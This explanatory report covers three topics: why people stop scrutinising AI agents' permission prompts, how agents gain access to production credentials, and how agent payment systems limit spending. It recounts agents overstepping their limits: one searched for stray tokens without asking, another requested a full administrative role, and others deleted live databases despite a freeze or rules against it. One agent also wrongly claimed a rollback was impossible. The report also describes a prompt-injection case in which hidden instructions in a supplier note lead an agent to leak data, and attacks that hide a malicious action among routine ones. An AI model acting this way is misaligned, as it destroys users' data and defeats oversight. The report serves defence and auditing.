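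Turan says this result follows from the assumed fatigue curve and isn't a finding about people. The curve is also generous because it starts at 100%, while real reviewers make mistakes even when fresh and Anthropic's testers started at about 17%. In Turan's simulation, an attacker who surrounds one malicious action with 50 routine ones gets the malicious action approved 40% of the time if the filter sends most routine actions to the reviewer. The Singapore Consensus describes work at Google DeepMind that anticipates real attacks of this kind.

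### Rare dangers

People are worse at finding things that rarely appear. Mitroff and Biggs, in *The ultra-rare-item effect*, studied millions of searches from a game in which players look for illegal items, much as airport screeners do. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

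The example rate of 5 dangerous requests per 1,000, or 0.5%, falls between those two groups. Any one kind of danger, such as a command that uploads passwords, would be rarer still. The comparison has limits, because a player has to find an object in a cluttered picture, while a permission prompt shows the user the command. But a user who expects nothing unusual may still approve the command before reading to the end.

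Browser warnings show how people treat alarms that are usually false. Akhawe and Felt recorded more than 25 million warnings in Chrome and Firefox during May and June 2013. Warnings about malicious software and fraudulent websites were almost always correct, and users clicked through between 9% and 23% of them. Both browsers also displayed a warning when they couldn't verify a website's identity, which often meant only that the owner had set up the site badly. Firefox users clicked through about a third of those warnings, and Chrome users clicked through 70.2%.

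So people do heed some warnings. The field data don't support Wang and colleagues' claim that users click through more than 90% of identity warnings without reading them. Akhawe and Felt found rates that high only in earlier laboratory tests of older browsers. The gap between Chrome and Firefox also shows that design matters. Firefox required three clicks and by default remembered the user's choice for each site, while Chrome required one click and showed the warning again on every visit.

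Agent prompts are more like the identity warnings than the malware warnings, because nearly all the prompts concern harmless actions. They also look much the same whether the action is listing a folder or deleting one. After hundreds of correct approvals, a user learns that approving is the right answer.

### Reliance on the agent

Users have reason to stop checking an agent that is usually right. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, trace this problem to what Bainbridge, writing about industrial automation in 1983, called an irony of automation. As a system takes over more of the work, its operators get less practice and know less about the current state of the task, so they are badly prepared to step in on the rare occasions when it fails.

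The same argument applies to an agent's permission prompts. Suppose an agent asks to run `git reset --hard`, which throws away changes not yet saved to the project's history. Whether this is safe depends on what unsaved work exists. A developer who made the last ten edits will know what is unsaved, but one who has spent the afternoon approving an agent's edits may not.

Mitchell and colleagues also describe automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's suggestion even when it is wrong. In research they review, experienced developers assumed that an agent would follow its plan and that code was correct if it passed its tests. Reading a plan carefully may therefore make a developer less attentive to the commands that follow.

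The evidence here is less direct than for habituation. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* is a position paper, and much of its support comes from other kinds of automation or from people's own accounts of losing focus. Mitchell and colleagues answer the objection that users will adapt, as they did with search engines, by arguing that a search engine returns results to evaluate while an agent asks for authority to act. Lost skill develops too slowly to explain a decline within one session, but it could help explain why people start from such a low level.

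### Commands that don't show their effects

Some users read the prompt and still can't tell what they are approving, because a short command can run a script they haven't seen. Long commands can be just as hard to judge. In an example from Zhong and colleagues, a user asked Codex to replace one word in a file. The approval prompt displayed a script that checked whether the file existed, prepared an error message, made the one-word change and then searched the file again. The prompt also included an option to stop asking for approval of `sed -i`, a command that can rewrite any file the user can edit.

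Phone permissions had the same weakness, even though users weren't asked constantly. *Android Permissions* (Felt, Ha and colleagues, 2012) surveyed 308 Android users and observed 25 more in a laboratory. At the time, Android listed an app's permissions once, before installation, and the user could only accept them all or cancel. In both groups, 17% paid attention to the list during an installation. Only 3% of survey respondents correctly answered all three questions about what specific permissions allowed. But 20% of the laboratory participants could describe a time when permissions had led them to cancel an installation.

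An approval prompt can also describe one step accurately and completely while the danger lies in earlier steps. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. The agent follows hidden instructions in a supplier's note and copies the full invoice records into `report.csv`, then asks to send that file to the auditor. The user has approved the recipient and the filename looks ordinary, so reading the prompt more carefully wouldn't help.

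Hossain and colleagues tested how people handle such requests. Each of 80 volunteers judged 12 requests, half of which broke the user's instructions. The 20 people who saw a conventional prompt approved 55% of the unsafe requests, compared with 24.2% in the group whose prompt stated the combined consequence. Volunteers had little time to tire over 12 requests, and unsafe ones were common, so missing information causes serious errors even when repetition and rarity do not.

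The volunteers with the conventional prompt still stopped 45% of the unsafe requests, about three times the share that Anthropic's testers caught, although many of the requests were subtle and Anthropic's commands were obvious. The volunteers' only job was to review requests, whereas the testers were trying to write code. The studies differ in too many ways to measure how much this matters, but the contrast suggests that what people expect and what they are trying to do matter at least as much as whether they can understand the command. Even people who are only reviewing can approve actions they shouldn't. In an experiment with 113 people without software backgrounds, participants approved many actions outside the task they had assigned (Yan, 2026, *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*).

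### The cost of stopping

Reading a prompt takes time away from the work. Wang and colleagues note that a single request to restructure a program's login code can set off dozens of prompts, and that each one makes the developer switch between their own work and the agent's. Giri and Raina quote a Kiro user who complained that constant approvals kill "momentum". Refusing is more disruptive than approving, because the task stops and the user has to work out what the agent should do instead.

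Volunteers who saw the conventional prompt in Hossain and colleagues' study took a median of 16.3 seconds per decision. If 5 in 1,000 requests are dangerous, a user working at that pace would spend about 54 minutes reading 200 prompts, on average, for each dangerous one. Many people wouldn't consider that a good use of their time, especially if they expect to be able to undo most mistakes. The time is easier to justify if the dangerous request would delete a customer database, but a user who approves prompts out of habit may not notice that the stakes have changed.

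Some users respond by removing the prompts. Zhong and colleagues collected reports of file misuse, and in 80 of them the user had turned on auto-approval.

### Testing a team's own approvals

Organisations may also have a legal reason to check whether their reviewers are paying attention. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires effective human oversight of high-risk AI systems. As Mitchell and colleagues summarise the Act, the people overseeing a system must be able to watch for anomalies, interpret its outputs, stay alert to automation bias, and override or reverse what it does. An organisation should check whether its use of an agent counts as high-risk and when the duty takes effect. Whether or not the Act applies, a log of approvals doesn't show that reviewers were capable of refusing.

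A team can measure this directly by planting harmless requests that look dangerous. Mitchell and colleagues call such planted errors canaries and recommend them as direct evidence of weakened judgement. A workable test has five steps:

1. Tell the team that planted requests will appear over the coming months, without saying when. Agree in advance who will see the results.

2. Write requests that any competent colleague would refuse, such as sending the project's password file to an unknown address or deleting the user's home folder. Avoid borderline cases. When Turan had a language model judge 125 actions in three different roles, the "pragmatic" reviewer considered 87 of them safe and the "cautious" one only 45. If two colleagues disagree about a planted request, drop it.

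3. Make sure that approval does nothing. The safest method is Anthropic's, which changes only the text on the screen. Check that clicking "don't ask again" doesn't save a real allow-rule. If the product can't display altered text, run the test in a disposable container with invented files and passwords and no network connection.

4. Choose the moment at random, so that some requests appear early in a session and others after 50 or more prompts. Use several kinds of danger, because people who have caught one fake upload will be watching for the next.

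5. Record the answer, the time it took and the number of earlier prompts in the session. Then tell the person straight away that it was a test.

Even a small test can reveal a serious problem. If a team catches none of 20 planted requests, its true catch rate is below about 14%, with 95% confidence. The reasoning is that a team with a true rate of 14% would miss any one request with probability 0.86, and would miss all 20 with probability 0.86²⁰, or about 5%. Higher rates make 20 misses in a row even less likely. Small tests are much less precise when the result falls in the middle:

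| Result | True catch rate, with 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 0 of 5 caught | Below 45% |
| 0 of 20 caught | Below 14% |
| 0 of 60 caught | Below 5% |
| 10 of 20 caught | Between 27% and 73% |
| 20 of 20 caught | Above 86% |

These figures assume that the results are independent, so 20 requests spread across a team are more informative about the team than 20 shown to one tired person. They also apply only to dangers as obvious as the planted ones, so a team that caught all 20 might still miss the altered `report.csv`.

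Planted requests have to stay rare, because people search harder when they expect to find something. At one in every 200 prompts, a test with 20 planted requests needs 4,000 prompts, or 400 each for a team of ten. If Kiro's rate of prompting is typical, that is about 25,000 tool calls. A team that wants an answer within a week will have to plant requests more often, and should treat its catch rate as an upper estimate. It should also count how many ordinary requests people refuse during the test, since someone who has become suspicious of everything will catch the planted requests too.

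Mitchell and colleagues suggest responding to missed canaries with a break, a change of reviewer or retraining. A team that catches none of 20 canaries should also decide what its agents can access as if nobody were reading the prompts.

### Other signs of lost attention

Ordinary logs can provide weaker evidence between tests. Decision time is the easiest to collect. In Akhawe and Felt's study, 47% of users who clicked through Chrome's identity warning decided within 1.5 seconds, while 47% of those who turned back decided within 3.5 seconds. Users clicked fastest through the most common type of error. Mitchell and colleagues recommend looking for review times that fall while the approval rate stays constant, or that don't rise as the agent's actions become more complex.

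A quick approval of `npm test` may reflect experience, so approval times are only comparable between similar commands. Approving a ten-line shell script in one second is a much clearer sign that nobody read it. Slow decisions are less informative, since the volunteers who spent a median of 16.3 seconds on a conventional prompt still approved more than half of the unsafe requests.

Comparing how often people refuse different types of request can show whether they distinguish between them. Chrome users clicked through 81.8% of warnings about an unrecognised certificate issuer but 57.4% of those about an expired certificate. Akhawe and Felt interpret this difference as a sign that at least some users were paying attention. A team can compare requests to delete files or send data elsewhere with requests to read a file. If people refuse both equally often and equally fast, they probably aren't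 telling them apart. At an approval rate of 97%, though, 1,000 prompts yield only 30 refusals, so a team may need months of data before the comparison is informative.

Comparing how many planted requests reviewers catch early and late in a session would show whether they need shorter sessions, but few teams can plant enough requests to measure the difference. With ten planted early and ten late, a decline as steep as the one in Anthropic's study would mean that reviewers caught one or two of the early requests and one or none of the late ones. Decision times are more practical for this purpose because every prompt adds a measurement. Mitchell and colleagues also propose tracking whether reviewers ask for more information when the stakes rise, for example by opening a script before approving it.

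All of these measurements monitor employees as well as agents. Mitchell and colleagues warn that managers could reuse the data to judge performance, and that a measure becomes less reliable once people have a reason to improve their scores. A developer who knows that fast approvals count against them can wait five seconds and then approve without reading.

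## Which production systems an agent's credentials can reach

If people approve requests without reading them, the damage an agent can do depends mainly on which systems it can reach. The most sensitive are production systems, which hold real data and which customers or staff depend on. Software teams usually also keep a separate copy for trying out changes, called a test, development or staging environment. A production database carries out any command that arrives with a valid credential permitting it, whether the command came from an engineer or from an agent that has misunderstood its task.

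### How an agent comes to hold production access

An agent can gain access to production systems by at least four routes, most of which don't require anyone to decide that it should have access.

One way an agent can get access is by inheriting its user's active logins. A developer who logs in to a cloud provider's command-line tool in the morning often stays logged in, so an agent running under the same account can use that login in the afternoon.

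Someone can also give the agent credentials. For example, a developer might paste a database's connection string (its address and password in one line of text) into the project's settings so that the agent can see how the tables are related. The same string often lets the agent change or delete those tables.

Agents sometimes find credentials on their own. In one incident from Anthropic's internal log, an agent hit a login error partway through a task. Without asking, it began searching for other tokens in configuration files and environment variables (settings that programs read when they start, often including passwords). Many harnesses let agents read files without asking for approval, so the user may not notice such a search until the agent uses what it found.

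The last route is a role broader than the task. Someone at Anthropic asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing information, and Claude tried to assign a role with full administrative control over the cloud account. Auto mode blocked the action. Without the block, whoever received the role could have deleted databases or created new users, and the role could have outlasted the session. To judge the request, a person would have had to know what the role permits, and its name may not make that clear.

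Access that someone granted to an agent is easier to manage than access it has because someone left a credential where the agent can find it. Granted access is usually recorded, for example in the agent's settings, and somebody can explain why it exists. A token in a forgotten file is not on any list of what the agent may use, so a manager can mistakenly believe that the company's agents have no production access.

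### What companies report

In October 2026 Illumio, which sells software for controlling connections between systems, published a survey of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers. Zorz (2026) reports in *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* that 70% now let AI handle some decisions and actions that would have needed a person's approval a year earlier. Roughly three in ten would let an agent change a production environment without anyone checking its work. While 84% said they could see how AI systems access data and other systems, only 49% said they could see and audit every action an agent takes.

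The 70% figure covers any decision that used to need approval, which could be as minor as sorting support tickets, so it doesn't show that 70% of companies let agents into production. The three-in-ten figure measures willingness rather than practice. Lagonsin (2026), *Illumio warns AI authority is outpacing security controls*, is a better guide to practice. It reports that 56% of respondents were willing to accept more cyber risk than a year before, and that 47% of that group permitted autonomous AI actions in production. That is about 26% of all respondents, and the total is higher if any of the others permit them too.

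Illumio has an interest in persuading companies to restrict access, and most of the other surveys have similar sponsors. The Cloud Security Alliance is a not-for-profit, but Aembit, which sells access controls for software, commissioned its March survey. According to Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human* (2026), 68% of organisations couldn't clearly tell an agent's activity from a person's. One would expect this when agents borrow their users' logins, because the log then records the user's name. Pogorelec (2026) writes in *40% of organizations struggle to retrace AI agents’ actions* that 40% of organisations in a report by the security company Palo Alto Networks struggled to retrace what their agents had done.

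Small differences in wording seem to affect survey results a lot. In a survey by the analyst firm EMA, 65% of enterprises had seen agents act beyond their intended scope (Mascellino, 2026, *65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope*). In Illumio's survey, 24% said that AI had produced or triggered an unauthorised action in the past year. An agent that edits an extra file has exceeded its scope, but few managers would report that as an unauthorised action. *Companies want autonomous IT operations but hesitate to let AI act alone* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that 77% of companies hesitate to let AI act without human approval. That is compatible with the 70% who let AI do more on its own, because a company can automate some decisions and remain nervous about the rest.

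Netskope (2026), another security vendor, asked more directly about access and found that agents could write to collaboration tools at 53% of organisations. Respondents can only report the access they know about, so these surveys probably undercount keys that people have left within an agent's reach, and a company will learn more by searching its own machines.

### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS makes software that car rental businesses use to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. On 24 April 2026 its coding agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the company's production database. PocketOS's founder, Crane, published an account titled *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. Railway, which hosted the database, published its own, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*.

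The agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment when it ran into credentials that didn't match. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume, which is a unit of storage on Railway. It found the token it needed in a file unrelated to the task and sent a single deletion request to Railway's API. Railway accepted the token and immediately deleted the volume, which held the production data. Crane says this took nine seconds.

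Smith (2026), in *The Cursor Agent That Deleted a Startup's Database in 9 Seconds*, describes the agent's credential as an AWS key, but Crane and Abdelwahab both describe a Railway token. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, and it was stored on the user's own machine.

They also differ on whether Crane could have chosen a weaker token. Crane says every Railway token had full power over the API. Abdelwahab says this one had account-wide scope, the broadest available, and that Railway also offered tokens limited to one workspace or to one project and environment. He concedes that the setup process didn't make the choice obvious. Both accounts could be largely right, because the narrower tokens he describes limit where they work but not what they can do there. If so, a token for managing domains in production could still have deleted the production volume. Railway's fourth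 option, for outside apps acting for a user, does allow finer permissions.

The Freedom of the Press Foundation attributes the deletion partly to a decision to give an agent access to production. By Crane's account, nobody made that decision; instead, the agent found a token with permissions its owner didn't know about. The project's rules prohibited the agent from running destructive commands unless the user asked for them, but those rules didn't stop the token from working.

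When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. That is plausible, and Anthropic lists mistaking a shared resource for a test resource as one reason agents take dangerous actions. But a model's explanation after the fact is more generated text and isn't reliable evidence of what led to the action.

#### Whether a confirmation would have helped

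One of Crane's main complaints is that Railway's API deleted the volume without asking for confirmation. Railway's dashboard already gave users 48 hours to undo the same deletion. Engineers discussing the case on Hacker News doubted that a confirmation would have changed anything, and one called it "a privilege issue, not an execution issue." They reasoned that an agent intent on deleting the volume would probably have answered "yes". Splitting the deletion into two requests wouldn't help much either, because the agent could look up the second request and send it.

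Crane's proposal is stronger than the version they criticised, because he wants a confirmation that an agent can't complete, such as one sent by text message. This would probably have prevented the deletion, but it would also stop legitimate programs that delete old data at night. Another suggestion in the thread was deletion protection, which Amazon offers on some services. It blocks deletion until someone sends a separate request to switch it off, so it reliably stops an agent only if the agent's credential doesn't allow that request.

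Railway now delays deletions through its API by 48 hours, as it does in the dashboard. The delay can prevent data loss even if the agent doesn't hesitate and nobody reads a prompt, but somebody has to notice the missing data in time.

#### The backups and the recovery

According to Crane, Railway stored a volume's backups in the volume itself, so deleting the volume also deleted its backups, and the newest copy PocketOS could restore was three months old. Abdelwahab writes that the deletion spread to the backups and made them look unavailable, but that Railway also keeps separate copies at another site in case of disaster. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Crane still didn't know whether Railway could recover anything.

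On the Saturday, people arrived to collect rental cars from businesses that had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the businesses reconstruct reservations from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. Railway later recovered the database, and Abdelwahab says the customer has all its data back. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* also reports the recovery. The main harm was therefore the time without the data. A copy outside Railway could have shortened that to the time needed to restore it. Railway has since added a delay before it deletes backups as well.

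### Two more live databases

In the earlier Replit case, an AI agent deleted a live database despite an explicit instruction to change nothing. Replit is a service for building and hosting software with an AI agent, and in July 2025 the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was documenting a trial of it on social media. Fortune (2025) reports that the project was under a "code and action freeze", which was supposed to prevent any change to production. The freeze had not removed the agent's access to the database, which held data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. Lemkin later wrote that a rollback had restored the data, although the agent had said this was impossible.

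Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced that the company would automatically separate development and production databases, improve its rollback system and add a planning-only mode for the agent. Separating the databases is the most useful of these changes because an agent connected only to a development database cannot reach customer data, even if it ignores a freeze.

In July 2026 another developer lost a website's live database after connecting Claude Opus 5 directly to it and allowing the agent to run commands and fix problems with the database's structure. *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* ("The database is destroyed. I am to blame"; Antipov, 2026) recounts the developer's Reddit post. Claude ran `prisma migrate diff`, a command from the database tool Prisma that compares versions of a database's structure. The command can use a temporary "shadow" database, which Prisma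 wipes and rebuilds. Claude gave the live database's address as the shadow database, so Prisma wiped the live one.

The reset affected all 22 tables, including users and reviews. Prisma rebuilt the database from outdated files that didn't include two of the tables, so those two disappeared altogether. Backups restored only part of the data, but this was a personal project, and the developer could recover much of the rest from other sources.

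Here the developer had granted the access deliberately, so a search for stray keys wouldn't have helped. A filter that looks for words such as "delete" or "drop" would have missed the command too. According to Madden (2026), *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database*, Prisma responded by removing both the shadow database and the reset command from version 8. That prevents this mistake, but an agent that can write to a live database can still damage it in other ways.

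### A procedure for limiting credentials

The steps below are listed in the order they should be done, because a team has to know a credential exists before it can narrow what the credential can reach. A team with only one free afternoon should remove stray production keys from the agent's machine (part of step 1) and then make an independent backup (step 5).

1. List every credential within the agent's reach. Log in to the account the agent runs under, and search its project folders, home folder, environment variables and saved logins. Don't ask the agent to do this, because any password it prints becomes part of the conversation that the harness sends to the model. For each credential, record what it opens, what it can do there, who created it and when it expires. Check the provider's documentation instead of relying on the credential's purpose, since Crane knew what the PocketOS token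 was for but not what it could do. Then delete the ones nobody needs and move the rest out of the agent's reach. This takes hours for each machine and somebody has to repeat it. Teams put it off partly because it turns up old keys that nobody can explain and nobody dares to delete.

2. Separate test systems from production. Give the agent its own database, preferably in a different account, and keep production credentials off the machine where it works. A separate deployment system can hold them and release changes after review. To check the separation, try to read a production record using only the agent's credentials, which should fail. The team has to pay for a second environment and keep it similar to the first. It also needs realistic test data, which is hard to produce without copying customers' records. Small teams often skip this step because working directly on the live system is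 quicker, and some faults appear only there.

3. Narrow the scope of each remaining credential. Limit both where it works and what it can do, starting with read-only access, and don't let the agent create or change roles without review. Some services don't offer the choice. According to Datta (2026), *Railway's security incident*, anyone with a connection string for Prisma's own database service can read and write the whole database, because the service has no read-only option. In that case, give the agent a copy of the data. Narrow access causes errors whenever the task needs something that nobody foresaw, and someone has to respond each time. Zorz quotes Raghu Nandakumara, an Illumio executive, who says that organisations plan to tighten access once they understand an agent better, "but that day rarely comes."

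4. Set an expiry date. A token that lasts an hour is much less likely to be usable when an agent finds it in an old file. Railway's own connection for AI tools uses short-lived tokens and doesn't store them on the user's disk. Expiry also limits theft. In October 2026 attackers decrypted stored secrets belonging to at most 1.85% of Railway's customer workspaces, as Cooper, Saraceno and colleagues (2026) report in *Incident Report*, and any of those keys that had already expired would have been useless to them. Replacing a key isn't enough unless the old one stops working, and Datta warns that creating a new connection string for Prisma's database service leaves the old one active. The cost is mostly in renewals. A key that expires overnight can stop a deployment, while one that never expires causes no visible trouble until someone misuses it, so teams tend to choose the second. Expiry wouldn't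 help against an agent that misuses a key while it is valid, and PocketOS lost its database in seconds.

5. Keep backups under a different credential. Go through the list from the first step and ask of each entry whether it could delete the backups as well as the data. If one could, store another copy with a different provider or account, using a login that the agent's machine doesn't hold. Then restore a copy into an empty database and time it, because a backup that takes three days to restore still means three days without the data. The team pays for storage and transfers, and for the hours spent on each rehearsal. Many skip this because the hosting company's dashboard already shows a list of backups and doesn't make clear what would delete them.

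6. Log what each credential does. Give the agent its own account so that its actions appear under its own name, and send the logs somewhere it can't edit them. Set an alert for deletions, for changes to roles and for any credential that someone uses from an unfamiliar machine. The extra account may need a paid licence, and somebody has to respond to the alerts. Lending the agent a developer's login takes no setup at all, which is probably the main reason teams do it. Logs rarely stop a fast deletion, but the 48-hour delay that Railway introduced is only useful to a customer who finds out within 48 hours.

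## How much money an agent may spend on its own

Payment details are credentials too, but an agent can misuse them without breaking anything. It may buy something the user didn't want, or place a sensible order repeatedly. How much the user could lose depends on how they let the agent pay and who enforces their limits.

### Four ways to let an agent pay

| Arrangement | What the user approves | When | What limits the agent |
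|---|---|---|---|
| Saved card in a browser | Use of the account, and single orders if the agent stops to ask | At login | The card's credit limit and the bank's fraud checks |
| Restricted payment token | One order, or spending within a session | At checkout or before the session | The payment processor or card network rejects charges outside the token's terms |
| Signed instruction | An exact order, or conditions for a later one | Before payment | The shop and the payment companies compare the order with what the user signed |
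| Funded wallet | The amount in the wallet | In advance | The balance, and any rules in the wallet's software |

An agent using a saved card clicks "buy" in a browser where the user is already logged in. On the card network, the purchase looks like any other order. Some shops turn agents away, and according to PYMNTS's *AI Agents Knock. Retailers Decide How Wide to Open the Door* (2026), Amazon blocks outside agents.

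A payment token is a substitute for a card number. In the Agentic Commerce Protocol, which OpenAI and the payment company Stripe developed, each token has a maximum amount, one merchant, one checkout session and an expiry time. The protocol's *Delegate payment* supports only one-time tokens, so a token for a $50 order can't be used for a second order. Mastercard's tokens for agents can be broader. The payments company Eco says they limit spending per session, the permitted merchants and the session's length, and that Mastercard's network checks those terms before it approves a charge.

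A signed instruction records what the agent may buy, and its digital signature lets the shop and the payment companies confirm that nobody has altered it. In Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), this instruction is called a mandate. *When AI starts buying for you, trust becomes the product* (Fourez, 2026) introduced Mastercard's version, Verifiable Intent, as a joint development with Google.

In Visa Intelligent Commerce, Visa issues a card token for one agent, and the user normally has to set up a passkey (a login tied to their device) before the agent can create a purchase instruction. The *Intelligent Commerce Developer Guide* (2025) from Cybersource, Visa's payment platform, requires each instruction to include a description, an expiry time and a "decline threshold" for the amount. The merchant's name and the quantity are optional. A computer can easily enforce an amount or an expiry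 time, but checking whether a product fits a written description is much harder.

With a funded wallet, the user moves money into an account that the agent's software controls. In 2025, the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase introduced x402, a protocol for paying from such wallets. When an agent requests something that costs money, such as a dataset, the server replies with a price. The agent's software signs a transfer and repeats the request with the payment attached, and nobody has to approve the individual payment. The transfer is usually in a stablecoin, a digital currency that tracks the dollar.

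### A purchase with the user present

Suppose a user asks an agent for running shoes. Under AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, the purchase goes as follows:

1. The agent finds the shoes and assembles an order. The shop signs the order, which commits it to the items and the price.
2. The agent passes the order to a "trusted surface". This is a screen that runs on ordinary code with no language model, so the user sees the order itself and not the model's description of it.
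3. The user approves the shoes, the price and the card, for example with a fingerprint. This creates two signed mandates, one for the order and one for the payment.
4. The company that holds the card details checks the payment mandate and releases a payment credential to the agent.
5. The shop compares the order mandate with the order it signed, and its payment processor charges the card. Both send back signed receipts.

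The payment mandate contains a code computed from the signed order, so the agent can't use the approval for one pair of shoes to buy another. The user can still approve an order without reading it, and participants in Yan's experiment approved purchases they hadn't requested.

### A purchase in the user's absence

AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* gives the example of a user who tells an agent, "buy these shoes for me when the price drops below $100." The agent repeats back what it expects to buy, and the user confirms and signs an "open" mandate that states the conditions and identifies the agent's signing key.

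Days later the price falls to $95. The agent assembles the order and signs it with its own key, without contacting the user. It then presents both documents, and the shop and the payment companies check that the order meets the conditions. A shop that isn't sure what the user wanted can require the user to confirm.

The user can restrict the price, the merchants, the card, the dates and the number of purchases. In a sample from AP2's *Payment Mandate*, the user allows the agent to spend up to $200 at one merchant for one hour, and the agent spends $199. The signature proves only that the user accepted those conditions. An agent that buys the wrong size for $95 still meets conditions that restrict only the shop and the price.

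### What changed in 2026

In September 2025, OpenAI launched Instant Checkout, which let people buy from merchants inside ChatGPT. It retired the feature in March 2026, saying that the first version wasn't flexible enough and that merchants could use their own checkouts instead. Fortune (2026) reports that the process was prone to errors and that the fee put merchants off. Modern Retail's *What went wrong with ChatGPT’s Instant Checkout* (2026) reports weak results. The research firm Forrester found that most merchants with ChatGPT apps appear to send customers to their own sites to pay.

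Then, in June, OpenAI announced a partnership with Visa, although Axios' *Visa plugs OpenAI into payments infrastructure* (2026) reported that the companies didn't yet know exactly what users would see. In November, OpenAI unveiled a "Wallet" that connects to American Express, Visa and Mastercard and lets agents pay within limits the customer sets, according to Wahba's *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test* (2026).

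The other systems are at different stages:

- **AP2:** Google has handed further standardisation to the FIDO Alliance, an industry group that sets login standards. AP2 works only where both sides have adopted it. In the Universal Commerce Protocol, a common format for orders between agents and shops, UCP activates the mandates only if the shop and the agent's platform both support them.
- **Visa:** Developers can apply for access to the live system. An agent can type its token into a shop's ordinary guest checkout, as Visa describes, so the shop may not need new software. A simpler connection for businesses, Intelligent Commerce Connect, was still a pilot when Visa (2026) announced it in April.
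- **Mastercard:** The first purchases with agent tokens have taken place, and 99% of card issuers can support them, according to The Paypers' *Strategic talks*. In June Mastercard launched a service for payments between machines, by card or stablecoin.
- **Stripe:** Its documentation for testing shared payment tokens, which carry an amount, an expiry time and a seller, still has a "private preview" label from Stripe.
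- **x402:** Developers can use it now, and AP2 includes a sample purchase that pays through it.

### Whether people are granting this authority

Companies have built a lot of payment infrastructure for agents, but there is little evidence that many people use it. PYMNTS's *Visa Credentials Reach 5.2 Billion as Network Expands Into Agentic Commerce* (2026) reports from an earnings call that Visa has nearly 50 AI partners in production and expects the number to double within months. That number doesn't show how many paying customers each partner has. Mastercard's 99% also measures readiness rather than use. On its earnings call, Visa also described promising signs in purchases between businesses, but Hobart-Williams (2026), in *Visa targets more agentic commerce amid thin transactions*, reports that the volume of AI-driven commerce remains low overall.

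Retailers' figures mostly describe people who shop with an AI's help and then make the purchase themselves. Wahba cites an estimate that Amazon's assistant supported $12 billion in extra sales last year, about 2% of Amazon's business, but a customer who takes a recommendation hasn't given an agent permission to spend. Visits to US retail sites from AI services rose 393% in a year, from a small base, and Bain & Co. found that AI assistants still account for less than 1% of retailers' web traffic. Target's chief executive said agentic shopping produced only a small amount of sales.

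Retailers may not be able to count the purchases that agents make. PYMNTS's *Retailers See AI Shoppers but Still Can’t Connect Visits to Sales* (2026) gives the example of a shopper whose agent finds a new retailer but who completes the purchase elsewhere. If an agent pays with a saved card, its order looks like the user's own. Payments through x402 appear on public blockchains, but one developer's program can make thousands of them, so the totals don't show how many people have funded a wallet.

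Wahba reports that 54% of adults have used AI for at least one shopping task, while 23% trust it to handle transactions for them. The 23% figure measures trust rather than use, so some of those people may never have let an agent pay. Companies with an interest in the results fund some of the polling. Visa, for example, paid for a Morning Consult poll in October.

The claim that people increasingly let agents spend money doesn't yet have good support. Use has probably grown since 2024, when almost none of these systems existed, but no public data track how many people allow it, how much their agents spend, or how often agents buy without a final confirmation. Useful figures would separate those purchases from orders the user approved at checkout.

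### Errors and experiments

Visa ran one of the larger recent tests in autumn 2026. It told 22 personal agents to buy a television, a laptop and a hair appliance, with 15 shopping trips for each agent. Of the 330 trips, 57% ended in a suitable purchase or at least a suitable suggestion. Many agents misunderstood the shopper's preferences or failed to ask obvious questions, such as whether the television had to work with a games console.

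An agent could also fail by finding nothing suitable, so the other 43% were not all mistaken purchases. But the test counted a good suggestion as a success, so it may overstate how often agents can complete a purchase correctly. Visa also sells the systems that would make such purchases more reliable. The result is still a good reason to keep the final confirmation for anything expensive or hard to return.

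In February 2025, Geoffrey Fowler of the Washington Post described a small error by OpenAI's Operator, an early agent that controlled a browser. Fowler asked it to find cheap eggs, and it bought a dozen for $31.43 including delivery, using a card saved with the grocery service Instacart. OpenAI had designed Operator to ask before buying, but the card would work even if the agent didn't ask.

In Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month. It chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers, while people did the physical work. The shop's net worth fell from about $1,000 to under $800. The steepest fall came when Claude bought a batch of metal cubes and priced them below cost. For a time, it also told customers to send payments to an account that didn't exist.

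*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) gave each model $500 in simulated money to run a vending machine business with a $2 daily fee. Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished with an average of about $2,218 over five runs, but only $476 in its worst run. In some runs, a model wrongly assumed a delivery had arrived and never recovered. Both experiments used older models, and current ones make fewer such mistakes. The spread between runs is still a reason not to set a spending limit by an agent's average performance.

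### Who bears the loss

Consumer law protects people well against thieves, but much less against someone they have authorised to pay. In the United States, Regulation Z limits a cardholder's liability for unauthorised credit card use to $50. Use counts as unauthorised only if the person using the card had no actual, implied or apparent authority. A user who gives an agent a card and tells it to shop has probably given it authority, even if it then chooses badly.

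Regulation E covers debit cards, and its official commentary describes a case much like an agent overspending. A consumer who lends a card to a relative is fully liable if the relative spends more than agreed, until the consumer tells the bank that the relative no longer has permission. Both rules refer to a "person", and it's unclear how far they apply to software. AP2's documentation lists the user, the agent's developer, the merchant and the payment companies as parties who might be accountable for a mistaken purchase, but leaves dispute procedures to others.

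| What went wrong | Who probably bears the loss |
|---|---|
| A thief uses the agent's token | The bank or the merchant, apart from the user's capped share |
| The shop sends the wrong goods | The merchant |
| The agent buys the wrong thing within its limits | The user, unless the shop accepts a return |
| The agent exceeds a signed limit and the payment goes through | Unsettled, but the signed limit is good evidence for the user |
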